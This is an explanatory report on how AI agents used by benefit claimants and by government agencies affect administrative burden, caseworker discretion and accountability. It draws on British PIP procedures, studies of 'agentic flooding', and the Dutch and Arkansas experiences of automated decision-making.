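# Discretion and accountability when citizens and government agencies both use AI agents

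## What happens when a person deals with a public agency, and what can AI agents take over?

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a person gets a disability benefit, how much tax a household owes, or whether a family must pay money back. For most of the history of the welfare state, one person filled in a form and another read it. Agencies have used software for part of their work for decades. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, the people who write to them have had software too, which can explain a rule, draft a claim or argue against a refusal.

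The newest software of this sort is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that can take steps towards a goal, such as searching, filling in forms or sending messages, with some autonomy. A claimant (anyone who seeks a benefit or service, or disputes a decision) may have one, and so may the agency. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) explain that a plain chatbot turns an input into an output, while an agent works through a sequence of steps and acts on other systems as it goes. Much of the software that has caused problems for agencies is simpler than either. The benefit systems of Florida, Texas and California ran on rules coded by programmers, and they typically failed because somebody had coded a rule wrongly. Agents that handle a whole case without a person are still rare on both sides, so the evidence about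 them comes mainly from tests and from people who use AI for a single step.

Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, illustrates those steps. It helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term condition; Scotland has its own version. In July 2026, the daily living part paid £76.70 or £114.60 a week and the mobility part £30.30 or £80, according to the GOV.UK guide *Personal Independence Payment (PIP)*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides claims.

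### Finding out and applying

The claimant first has to find out that PIP exists and that they might qualify. Eligibility is not obvious. Someone with a job and savings can qualify, and someone with severe anxiety can get the mobility part without a physical disability, but the difficulty must be present on more than half the days over 12 months. Caseworkers, the officials who handle individual cases, usually have no part in this stage, and a claimant who needs help may turn to relatives or a charity such as Citizens Advice.

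Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, call this effort a learning cost. It is one of three costs that make up administrative burden, their term for people's experience of dealing with the state as onerous. Compliance costs are the forms, the documents and the replies to officials' demands. Psychological costs are the stigma of claiming, the stress, and the sense of losing control over one's own affairs. Learning costs alone can keep people away. In surveys the paper cites, 43% of those eligible for a large US tax credit for low earners did not know about it. Burdens also have legitimate uses, since an agency that pays only some people has to find out who they are. The level of burden is partly a political choice, and in Wisconsin the burden of getting public health insurance rose and fell with the governor's philosophy.

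*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each of the three costs with things an agent can do for a claimant. To reduce learning costs, an agent can explain the rules in plain language, check a person's details against the eligibility conditions, and watch for entitlements the person never thought to look for. An agency can offer similar help itself, as Ukraine has begun to do with its agent-based service Diia.AI. Such services can also give bad advice, as when New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

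Describing a public service is easier for AI than reaching it online. In *RADAR*, a World Bank study, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) asked four language models everyday questions about 20 public services in each of 166 countries. They also had automated agents look for the official online entry point for a single service, usually the issue of a birth certificate. In every country the score for describing services was higher than the score for reaching them, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries. The two scores use different marking schemes, so the size of the gap means less than its consistency. The description score also rewards answers that cite official sources but doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. The tests date from early 2026, and newer agents presumably navigate better. Some of the barriers the agents met, such as controls against bots, may exist for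 good security reasons.

A PIP claim normally starts with a phone call during office hours, in which the claimant answers basic questions. The claimant then has one month to return a form called "How your disability affects you", along with any supporting papers they have, such as prescription lists, care plans or a doctor's letter. At the agency, caseworkers take the call, register the papers and work out whether they need more.

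An agent could ask the claimant about an ordinary day, turn the answers into the terms the form uses, find and attach the documents, and track the deadline. The phone call is harder to hand over, because the DWP lets someone else make it only if the claimant is present. The claimant also stays answerable for the claim's contents. A person who gives wrong information can face a penalty or a court case, so an agent that embellishes would put its user at risk. The agency's agent could check that a form is complete, sort claims by urgency and write the letter asking for a missing page. Agencies in some countries already use AI tools for screening, sorting and standard letters, as Schmitz and colleagues note, and a few let software handle routine cases.

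If the papers leave questions open, a health professional talks to the claimant for about an hour, in person, by phone or by video, and may ask for some simple movements. An agent could help the claimant prepare and could summarise the recording for the official, but it cannot show how far the claimant can bend.

### The decision

The claimant can then only wait for the letter while the DWP considers whether they can do each everyday task safely, how long it takes them, and whether they need help. If the DWP makes an award, it also sets the length, at first from nine months to ten years, depending on whether the claimant's needs are likely to change.

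Two careful officials could read the same file and disagree about whether somebody cooks "safely". Discretion is the room an official has to choose between lawful outcomes, or to judge how a rule fits a case. Lipsky (1980) gave the classic account of how officials use it in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, which covers welfare workers, police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, all of whom deal with the public directly and decide a good deal on their own. He argued that managers cannot remove that freedom, because the situations are too complicated to write down in advance and because people want officials to respond to individual circumstances. Detailed rules do not necessarily limit it either. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could only apply them selectively.

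Heavy workloads turn this freedom into policy. Lipsky's officials had too many cases and too little time to look into them. An observer of one criminal court saw judges dispose of 72% of cases in a minute or less. Legal aid lawyers responsible for 80 to 100 clients were actively working for about a dozen. People in that position find shortcuts, which, in Lipsky's words, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If most of the lawyers in an office neglect the same kind of case, neglecting those cases is in effect the office's policy, even though nobody adopted it.

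An AI agent at the agency could relieve some of this pressure by summarising the file, checking it against the rules, drafting the letter and recommending an outcome. If the official then approves whatever the agent produces, the decision is automated, meaning that software made it with no human judgment on that case, or only nominal judgment. Someone still chose how the system treats borderline cases, but that person is probably not the official named on the letter.

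The reasons in the letter need particular care because a language model can write a fluent explanation of almost any outcome, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that such text need not reflect the actual basis of the decision. The claimant's agent can compare the letter with the form and the medical evidence to find what the official seems to have missed, but if the stated reasons are not the real ones, the agent will answer the wrong argument.

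### Review, appeal and correction

A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the DWP to look at it again, normally within one month. The DWP calls this internal review mandatory reconsideration. According to the GOV.UK guidance *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, the office that made the decision reconsiders it, then sends a notice with its reasons and the evidence it relied on. The claimant needs this notice to appeal to a tribunal that is independent of government, and usually has another month to do so. A judge there hears both sides. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal is possible if the tribunal's decision was wrong for a legal reason.

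Claimants face more writing, deadlines and stress at these stages, and many give up. A caseworker has to reopen a file that a colleague had closed, and may have to defend the decision before a judge. AI agents can help claimants and caseworkers with the paperwork. But if the agency uses the same model to prepare the original decision and the review, the model may well repeat any mistake it made the first time.

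Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, gave a small demonstration of the claimant's side in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* in April 2026. He asked an agent called OpenClaw whether the council tax band of his house was fair. It reported that the band was higher than those of all his neighbours and proposed next steps, and then he stopped it. He believes it would have collected floor areas and sale prices, written the appeal and submitted it, for about 12 pence. That is plausible, but he didn't test it.

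An appeal also makes the agency answer to somebody else. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a PIP appeal, the DWP is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. Publishing the decision rules would make the DWP more transparent, but for Bovens that is not enough for accountability, since no particular body would have to examine them. The consequences can come from outside the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce a finding, but parliament can put pressure on the minister.

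Software fits this scheme only partly, because it can produce an explanation but cannot face consequences. An official or the agency therefore has to be held accountable in its place. An official who does not know why the agent recommended a refusal will not be able to explain much to the judge.

Even a successful appeal may leave most of the problem in place. Individual correction is when a tribunal fixes a wrong decision in one person's case. If the error came from a rule, a data source or a program, it will also be in other people's files, including those of people who never appealed. Reaching them takes systemic correction, which means changing whatever caused the error and reopening every case it affected. Unlike a caseworker's slip, which may affect only one file, a coding error affects every file that meets the same condition.

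### Payment and debt

PIP is paid every four weeks, and the case stays open. The claimant has to report changes straight away, such as a hospital stay or more than four weeks abroad. The DWP may also review the award, and the claimant then has a month to return another form. A claimant who was overpaid may have to repay the money even if the overpayment was a mistake. Caseworkers check the reviews and calculate the debts. A claimant's agent could notice that a change needs reporting, or check the arithmetic of a debt. An agency's agent could compare records across databases and send out repayment demands by itself. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the best-known failures of automated welfare administration, the state was trying to recover money it had paid to claimants.

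### Four arrangements

AI can enter this process at either end, which gives four arrangements to compare.

| Arrangement | What mainly limits claims and appeals | Who works through the file | What the claimant has for contesting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | The claimant's time, knowledge and stamina | A caseworker with too many cases | Their own effort, or a human adviser |
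| AI only at the agency | The claimant's time, knowledge and stamina | Software, with or without real human judgment | Their own effort, against a decision that software prepared |
| AI only with the claimant | Eligibility rules, deadlines and any fees | A caseworker with too many cases and more to read | An agent that drafts at almost no cost |
| AI on both sides | Whatever each side does in reply to the other | Software, with or without real human judgment | An agent that drafts at almost no cost |

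Separate studies of AI at the agency and AI with the claimant can't simply be added up to show what happens when both have it, because each side adapts to the other. For example, an agency that sorts letters with AI has tuned its system to letters that people wrote. Once AI agents write them, a well-argued letter no longer suggests that the sender had a lawyer or a strong case. The agency therefore adjusts its system, which gives the agents' suppliers a reason to adjust theirs.

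In some public services, people and agencies already both use AI. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe how Brazil's courts began to triage cases with AI and then faced a growing number of cases filed with AI's help. They call the pattern an arms race and expect any advantage in it to be temporary. Schmitz and colleagues report that some applicants for disability benefits in Brazil submitted AI-generated medical certificates, and the authorities introduced AI tools to detect them. This is one of 84 possible cases they collected of agentic flooding, in which AI use increases the number or complexity of requests and strains a service. In 21 of the cases, the government had introduced AI tools explicitly in response. The collection cannot prove that AI caused the surges, because it relies on the accounts of officials and other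 credible sources. Nearly all the government tools handled one step, and members of the public mostly used AI to write text and did the rest by hand. The collection is therefore good evidence that agencies adapt, but only indirect evidence about two agents responding to each other.

Lipsky's older work gives another reason to doubt that the effects of agencies' and citizens' AI agents simply add up. He observed that demand for public services tends to grow until it uses up the available capacity, much as new lanes on the Long Island Expressway filled with new drivers. An agency that doubles its speed with AI might expect shorter queues if claimants still wrote every letter themselves, but the extra capacity may fill up much faster if they have agents.

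An agency can also respond without AI, by restoring some of the burden that the agents removed. Governments had done this or were considering it in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia, for instance, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, which people who write their own requests would also have to pay.

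## How far have citizens and agencies adopted AI so far?

Agencies cannot simply count the claimants who use AI, because a benefit form filled in with a chatbot's help looks much like any other. Chatbot companies can see more of this use. According to Schmitz and colleagues, researchers at Google classified about 1% of requests to its Gemini models as requests for help in dealing with government. That figure does not measure how many of those people went on to send anything to an agency.

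The broadest evidence from the agencies' side is Schmitz and colleagues' August 2026 study of agentic flooding. Its percentages are easy to misread without knowing how cases came to be included.

### How the flooding study found its cases

The researchers searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries. Ten of the areas are public services such as benefits, health and tax, and the other three are public consultations, complaints to regulators, and freedom of information. The countries are the UK, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Denmark, Estonia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Brazil and Australia. For each area in each country, a language model with web search proposed services that AI use might be flooding. This gave 2,288 candidates, about 190 per country.

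Schmitz removed 78 of them by hand. Language models then gathered evidence on the rest and reviewed it, and Schmitz accepted or overruled each recommendation, which was nearly always to drop the case. A case stayed in only if it met three criteria:

1. AI could plausibly make the service cheaper to use in some specific way, for instance by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Demand had changed in a way that fits this mechanism, according to official statements or another good source. Rising numbers alone did not count.
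3. The government, or a reputable outside source such as an established news outlet, had attributed the change to AI.

The third criterion excluded the most candidates. In the end 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions remained, fewer than one candidate in twenty.

| Feature of the case | Share of the 84 cases |
|---|---|
| Officials attributed the change to AI | 69% |
| Only outside sources attributed it to AI | 31% |
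| Requests became more complex | 90% |
| Requests became more numerous | 60% |
| Requests became both more complex and more numerous | 50% |
| Main mechanism was cheap text from a language model | 87% |

Complex submissions are often long, and some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Only nine of the cases concern benefits and social protection, compared with 19 in courts and legal services, so the percentages describe public administration in general better than they describe welfare.

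Schmitz and colleagues offer two explanations for why text that people submit by hand dominates the cases. The first is that text generation is more mature than the ability to operate a website. The second is that officials can recognise AI writing in a long letter, whereas a form made of short fields looks the same whoever filled it in. If the second explanation accounts for much of the pattern, agents may already be completing structured forms without officials noticing, and those cases would be missing from the study.

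The collection cannot show how common flooding is, because it includes only positive cases and the share of each country's services that the search effectively covered is unknown. It also cannot prove that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases include figures on volume over time, and some of the plotted series began to rise before ChatGPT was released. The collection could still undercount surges caused by AI, because it leaves out any that nobody has publicly blamed on AI.

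They argue that any other explanation would need many separate sources to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame an outside cause rather than discuss its own staffing. Officials have better evidence that AI has made letters more complex than that it has made them more numerous. They can see the change in style when they read the letters, but a rise in the number of letters could have several causes.

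Some other accounts of the trend rest partly on the same work. The Dutch research organisation TNO reports in *When AI floods government services* (2026) that Dutch municipalities are receiving more objections. It also describes a case in which a municipality and a court spent a lot of time refuting arguments that cited sources ChatGPT had probably invented. TNO prepared the article with Schmitz, and Loosemore's warning in Computer Weekly draws on a dashboard that Schmitz built. The court case is useful evidence, but neither article is an independent check on the study's overall picture.

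### What claimants use

Most people who use AI to deal with agencies seem to use the general chatbot they already use for other tasks. It explains a letter or drafts a reply, which they paste into a form or an email. This costs little and needs no cooperation from the agency.

Others go through a company. Claims management firms have long used templates to submit compensation claims in bulk, for delayed flights or for personal injuries in the UK. Schmitz and colleagues note that companies now advertise AI for similar work, citing the American service DoNotPay. A firm that keeps a share of each successful claim has a reason to look for more claims, whereas a claimant usually wants to settle one. Easier drafting could therefore increase claims from firms faster than claims from individuals, although the study doesn't separate the two.

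There are also tools made specifically for benefits. Loosemore dates the first to 2022 and notes that appeals against British benefit decisions have risen by over 60% since then, but the timing alone cannot show that the tools caused the rise. A more ambitious tool would use a person's records to find benefits they are missing and submit the applications. TNO says such tools may come once people give agents access to their records.

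By late 2026 there was still little sign of claimants' agents using government portals on their own. In August, Schmitz and colleagues reported finding none in their cases. In September, Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reported that Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of the welfare payments agency Services Australia, and Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, agreed that government was still far from dealing with customers' agents directly. Thorpe said that customers were increasingly experimenting with agents in everyday life.

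Their main obstacle is identity. An agency that pays money has to know who is asking, and Thorpe said that Australia lacks the "plumbing" to establish on whose behalf an agent is acting. He also raised liability, asking what the government owes a person who sets up an agent carelessly if it then does something wrong. Despite these problems, a claimant may still be able to give an agent their own password, and the agency might then see what looks like an ordinary visit by the account holder.

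AI agents can already fill out government forms, but evidence that claimants deliberately use them to do so is much harder to find. In October the New York Times reported, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), that Anthropic's agents, acting on their own, had filled out visa applications on the US State Department's website. TNO similarly notes that the technology for an agent to call an office with a synthetic voice already exists, but few people have adopted it.

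### Government chat assistants

Agencies have been most willing to use language models to answer general questions, and the UK has published unusually detailed results. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two public pilots. The Service, which builds the tool, reported 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest test.

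Many of the other 10% answered only part of the question. Assessors counted these as inaccurate because an accurate answer had to meet every standard for published guidance. The missing part could still matter to a claimant, for example if it was a deadline. The tool answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. In a survey of people who used it in the government's app, 73% found it useful, but the survey had only 45 responses.

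GOV.UK Chat cannot access a person's records. Some users in the pilots wanted an adviser who could, and the Government Digital Service is working on a way to refer people to the right department. By late summer 2026 the assistant was available in the GOV.UK app, though the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still labelled it experimental.

In September 2026, the United States launched America.gov, a portal that uses Google's AI to answer questions about benefits, eligibility, fees and deadlines, drawing on more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). The portal only provides information for now, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. Mistakes would then be much more likely to affect somebody's case.

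### The British plan for a national agent

The UK government's August 2025 press release, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, announced plans for an optional agent that could fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments for people. Someone moving house might ask it to change the address on their digital driving licence and register them with a new doctor. The government intended to start with jobs and training, continue only if each stage worked, and offer the agent nationwide from late 2027 at the earliest.

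Two days later the Government Digital Service (2025) published a tender for the pilot, under the name GOV.UK Companion. It expected the contract to run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027, and to cost the government nothing. In January 2026, as AI News (2026) reported, the government chose Anthropic, whose Claude models already powered the latest version of GOV.UK Chat.

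The plans for the first version are more modest than the press release. Anthropic describes an assistant that would mostly offer guidance to jobseekers: it would give career advice, explain the support available, help people get training and direct them to the right service. It would also remember earlier conversations if the user agreed. Transactions were still at the stage of "product explorations" in December 2025, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), and the Service was looking for departments willing to take part. It was still experimenting in March 2026.

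As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the pilot's results or a firm launch date. A national service could still launch in late 2027, but there is little public evidence that it will.

If it arrives, the Companion will be an agent that the state supplies to act for claimants. It could help people who would never pay for an agent themselves, and it would avoid part of the identity problem because the government would control both ends of the connection. But none of the uses announced so far involves disputing a decision, so a person who wanted to challenge the DWP would probably still turn to a charity or a commercial chatbot.

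### Tools for one step of a case

Government agencies mostly use AI to help staff with individual tasks. *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (Trendall, 2026) lists British pilots that supported planning decisions, tax compliance, probation casework and hospital discharges. One tool, Extract, turns paper maps and old planning files into data. Its rollout to local authorities was under way in July 2026.

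The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) concluded that departments could find worthwhile uses for AI and test them in live settings. The Service had helped run the programme, so the report is better evidence that departments used the tools than that the tools improved anyone's case.

The newest British example is a partnership announced in November 2026, in which government engineers will build tools in Liverpool for jobseekers aged 16 to 24 and their advisers. Work starts in January 2027. The tools may combine records from several public services to show who might need support. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) says that trained professionals will always make the decisions, but a tool that identifies who might need support will still influence whom those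 professionals see first.

Services Australia also prefers not to have AI deal directly with the public for now. Thorpe told the September conference that he saw a role for AI agents in helping staff explain payments and obligations. He said the agency was considering this approach for its contact centre. Its first strategy for AI and automation, from May 2025, did not explicitly mention agents.

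People have few ways to check which of these tools were used in their case. British departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under a common standard, but in mid-2026 the Government Digital Service was still encouraging departments to publish them, and the records are probably incomplete.

### Systems that decide

Software that decides cases is much older than chatbots. Rystrøm and colleagues sort what people call AI into five types. Hand-coded systems, such as the troubled state benefit systems in Florida, Texas and California, follow rules that programmers wrote. Glass-box and black-box systems both learn their rules from data, but people can follow only the results of glass-box systems. The other two types are agents and general-purpose systems, which include language models.

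Even simple hand-coded systems can do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule is easy to understand, but depending on how maternity leave is recorded, it could exclude women who have just had a child.

Statements about AI adoption are hard to compare because they can describe very different systems and uses. An agency that "uses AI to decide claims" may be running rules from the 1990s, while one that "uses a language model" may use it only to draft letters. Researchers blur the difference too. In a sample of highly cited papers on public administration, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

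A few countries leave routine cases to software, but Schmitz and colleagues know of no government that has used agents more comprehensively. So for now, the software with the most power over claimants is generally the least sophisticated. Language models have spread quickly in the work around these decisions, namely the advice beforehand and the paperwork before and after.

### Services where both sides use AI

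The best evidence that citizens' and agencies' uses of AI already interact is the 21 cases in which governments responded to the public's use of AI with tools of their own. These include Brazil's disability benefit and British consultations on local development plans. In the consultations, residents submit comments written with AI's help, and authorities use AI to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments.

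An authority can summarise a thousand consultation comments and lose little if it misreads one, but it owes each benefit claimant a correct decision. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether the governments' tools worked, and their data do not show whether any of those tools processed a particular person's AI-written text.

Citizens' AI agents handling cases with government agents is still a forecast. Sawade imagined telling his agent in mid-July, "can you please just fill out my income tax return?", and leaving it to deal with the government's agents, but he described this as a long way off.

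## What is caseworker discretion for, and where does it go when software decides?

Benefit rules can't list every situation in which a person might need help. A claimant returns a form three weeks late because she was in hospital. A student applies for a means-tested grant, but his father runs a small shop and keeps no proper accounts. A caseworker can decide whether the hospital stay excuses the delay and estimate how much the shop probably earns. Software can make these decisions too, but only after somebody has decided how it will treat late forms and missing accounts.

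### The case for and against discretion

General rules sometimes produce results that the people who wrote them would not have wanted, and an official who knows the case can notice when this happens. Officials can also notice things that no form asks about. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student grants office worked before it had computers. Its staff dealt with more or less the same students every year, and they sometimes phoned to find out how a student was doing or asked the dean about the student's progress. Such a call could reveal distress that staff could only guess at from a late form.

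Staff in that office also decided that a girl should get a smaller grant than a boy, because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. Like the phone calls, these decisions used knowledge that no form would have recorded.

Evidence of this kind of favouritism and prejudice is mostly anecdotal, but inconsistency can be measured. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of winning disability benefits at a hearing could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, describes inconsistent decisions by low-level officials as one of the endemic problems of US federal agencies. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue more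 broadly that automation is worth considering because officials, like all humans, are prone to error.

Good judgment is much harder to measure than inconsistency. A researcher can show that two judges differ just by comparing their award rates in similar cases, but showing that an official was right to bend a rule requires knowing the correct answer, which is often what the parties disagree about. Statistical evidence therefore tends to support the critics of discretion, even if discretion does a lot of good.

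Dutch child benefit offers some indirect evidence of how much work can't be reduced to fixed rules. It is about as simple as a benefit can be, since parents qualify if they have a child under 18. Yet *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made only 77% of the decisions in 2014. Civil servants made the rest, either because the system had flagged a fraud risk or because the case had an international side, such as a birth abroad, that was too complicated or expensive to code. People were still needed, though the figure doesn't measure how well they decided those cases.

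### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers changed large agencies in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, a program assesses the case and the official mainly enters data or approves the result. A system-level bureaucracy handles routine cases without staff, and an official looks at a file only if the citizen objects.

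| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store records | Assess cases | Run the whole process |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None in routine cases |
| Staff at the core of the agency | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying them out |

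The student grants office went through all three stages. In the mid-1960s its first computers only stored information and printed decisions, but each step that the office automated forced it to standardise the step before. A printed template needs fixed categories of decision, fixed categories need a standard assessment, and a standard assessment needs the same information about everybody.

By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had awarded grants. Students later began entering their own data, so the agency gradually stopped needing the clerks too.

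Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver might give a warning or a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. A prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras recorded most speeding and a central agency sent out fixed fines. The driver's manner no longer affected the outcome, but the law also stopped allowing reductions for missing signs. Bovens and Zouridis consider this rigidity a form of arbitrariness because it ignores circumstances that ought to count.

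Discretion in these agencies moved to the people who turn laws into software, who have to define vague terms, choose the data and decide which systems to connect. When designers coded the rules on students' travel expenses, they chose an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. Unlike Lipsky's caseworkers, a designer can make policy for every case at once, without meeting any of the people affected. The Dutch changes happened so gradually that politicians never explicitly debated whether they wanted them.

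This account applies best to agencies that make many similar decisions under "if this, then that" rules. It is easier to write such a rule about a child's age than about whether a PIP claimant can cook "safely". Bovens and Zouridis left open whether work such as teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

When Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020, they found that software developers had gained more freedom and that data analysts had joined them. Analysts look for patterns in the records, for example to decide which tax returns deserve a closer check. In the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems, programmers had added to the software for so many years that even IT experts could no longer isolate the decision rules. As a result, officials had nowhere to look up which interpretation of the law the software applied.

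Ministers and senior managers still formally approve changes to such systems, and some frontline staff keep a little influence through how they enter a case. Zouridis and colleagues also discuss research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that frontline discretion had survived but become hidden. An official may be able to get the outcome they want by describing the claimant's situation differently. If so, the agency has less control over its staff than its managers think, and the record shows only the description the official chose.

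### Artificial discretion and the indifferent bureaucrat

The systems in these Dutch studies mostly followed rules that people had written. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) consider what happens when AI also takes over some of the judgment. They define artificial discretion as the use of AI to support or automate administrative discretion. It could help with five problems they see in human decisions: inaccurate predictions, uneven quality, bias, corruption and high labour costs.

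They recommend choosing between people and AI task by task. An agency can automate tasks that need little discretion, but where the facts are messy or the goals are unclear, AI should support an official instead. They compare AI with the official who would otherwise do the task, not with a perfect decision-maker. This is sensible, because overworked officials also make mistakes. But they acknowledge that it is unclear how much discretion a task can involve before people do it better. They also warn that AI is so easy to scale up that it invites overambitious projects.

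Comparing single tasks can miss effects on the agency as a whole. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI in public administration often resembles a street-level bureaucrat more than a neutral tool or a policymaker, so we can ask about its moral dispositions as we would a new colleague's. She argues that it often acts as an indifferent bureaucrat, and that using it can make the dispositions within an agency too uniform.

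In an office of twenty caseworkers, some will be strict, some will be sympathetic, and they may argue with each other about difficult files. If one model replaces all twenty, it brings the same tendencies to every unusual case. But variety among caseworkers doesn't help a claimant who loses because she was assigned the strictest one. Whether uniformity is a loss depends on why caseworkers differ. Replacing a sympathetic caseworker makes decisions worse if she notices facts that others miss. If she simply approves more claims of every kind, uniform treatment may be fairer, provided the standard is decent.

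McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, disagrees that an algorithm has discretion. He thinks the danger is that automation changes the relationships between the people and institutions around it, which can reduce their discretion and their commitment to the decision. His view makes it easier to see who has lost the power to make an exception, while Vredenburgh's helps explain how the system feels to the person affected by the decision.

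### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment

One Arkansas programme shows both problems. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks like washing, dressing and eating. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. Younger disabled people could get up to 56 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

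In January 2016, Arkansas merged two care programmes into one called ARChoices. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal Medicaid agency approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours of care. Nurses still visited people, but they now worked through 286 questions on a computer, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. An algorithm then sorted each person into a level of need, each with a standard number of hours. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, Arkansas had moved from a street-level to a screen-level bureaucracy.

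Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. Her care fell from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47% of participants had their hours cut. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) reports that claimants who sued in the state courts alleged their hours were cut by an average of 43%.

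The cuts alone don't prove that the nurses were right. State officials argued that the old method was open to favouritism and that the tool was more objective, but recipients replied that the state had no evidence of such bias. The software errors are harder to defend. During Jacobs's trial, a lawyer for the state admitted that the wrong calculation had been used to set her hours. The Markup (2020) reports that the company supplying the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. A designer of the underlying method disputed that leaving out diabetes was an error, but the supplier admitted coding cerebral palsy wrongly.

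Lawyers found these problems only by going to court. Ordinary appeals had revealed very little. At one point, Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the challenge, counted 196 people who had appealed, only nine of whom had won. A claimant could argue that she needed more help, but she could not know that a program had mishandled her diagnosis.

In November 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas gave Jacobs a partial victory in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). Judge D. P. Marshall agreed that the state had not given her proper notice, but rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards. The state had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change.

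In February 2017, seven other claimants won a temporary order in state court, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it that November. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not told the public clearly enough what the new method would change. He barred the state from using the method to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. In practice, the algorithm was "thrown out by a court", as *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the claimants' lawyers, puts it. But neither judge ruled out setting care hours by formula or found that the hours were too few.

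Legal Aid argued that the state could go back to using nurses. This was ruled out in an email to the state's Medicaid director, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Arkansas eventually replaced the system with another algorithmic one. Under the new system, 30% of participants were found entirely ineligible, according to a later part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. In 2023, the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over three people whose care it had cut while they were appealing, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

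The nurse at Jacobs's bedside could see what 11 fewer hours would mean but could no longer do anything about it, because the nurses' discretion had passed to other people. The designers of the assessment chose which answers counted, the supplier turned their method into code, and state officials decided how many hours each level received. The officials' choice probably mattered most, since allowing more hours would have prevented many of the cuts. Yet De Liban said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

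### Would a language model bring judgment back?

The Arkansas algorithm could use only the answers its designers had chosen to score. A language model can also process a letter in which a claimant's son says he has started working nights, and flag that nobody will be there to turn his mother over in bed. Because language models can use unstructured information like this, an agency no longer has to standardise every step before the decision.

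Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI moves discretion between levels of government instead of simply adding to it or taking it away. They are hopeful that language models can help officials make judgments that are better informed and easier to trace, because officials can question a model and refine its answers. Their paper is mainly conceptual, and the benefit depends on officials having the time and confidence to disagree with the model.

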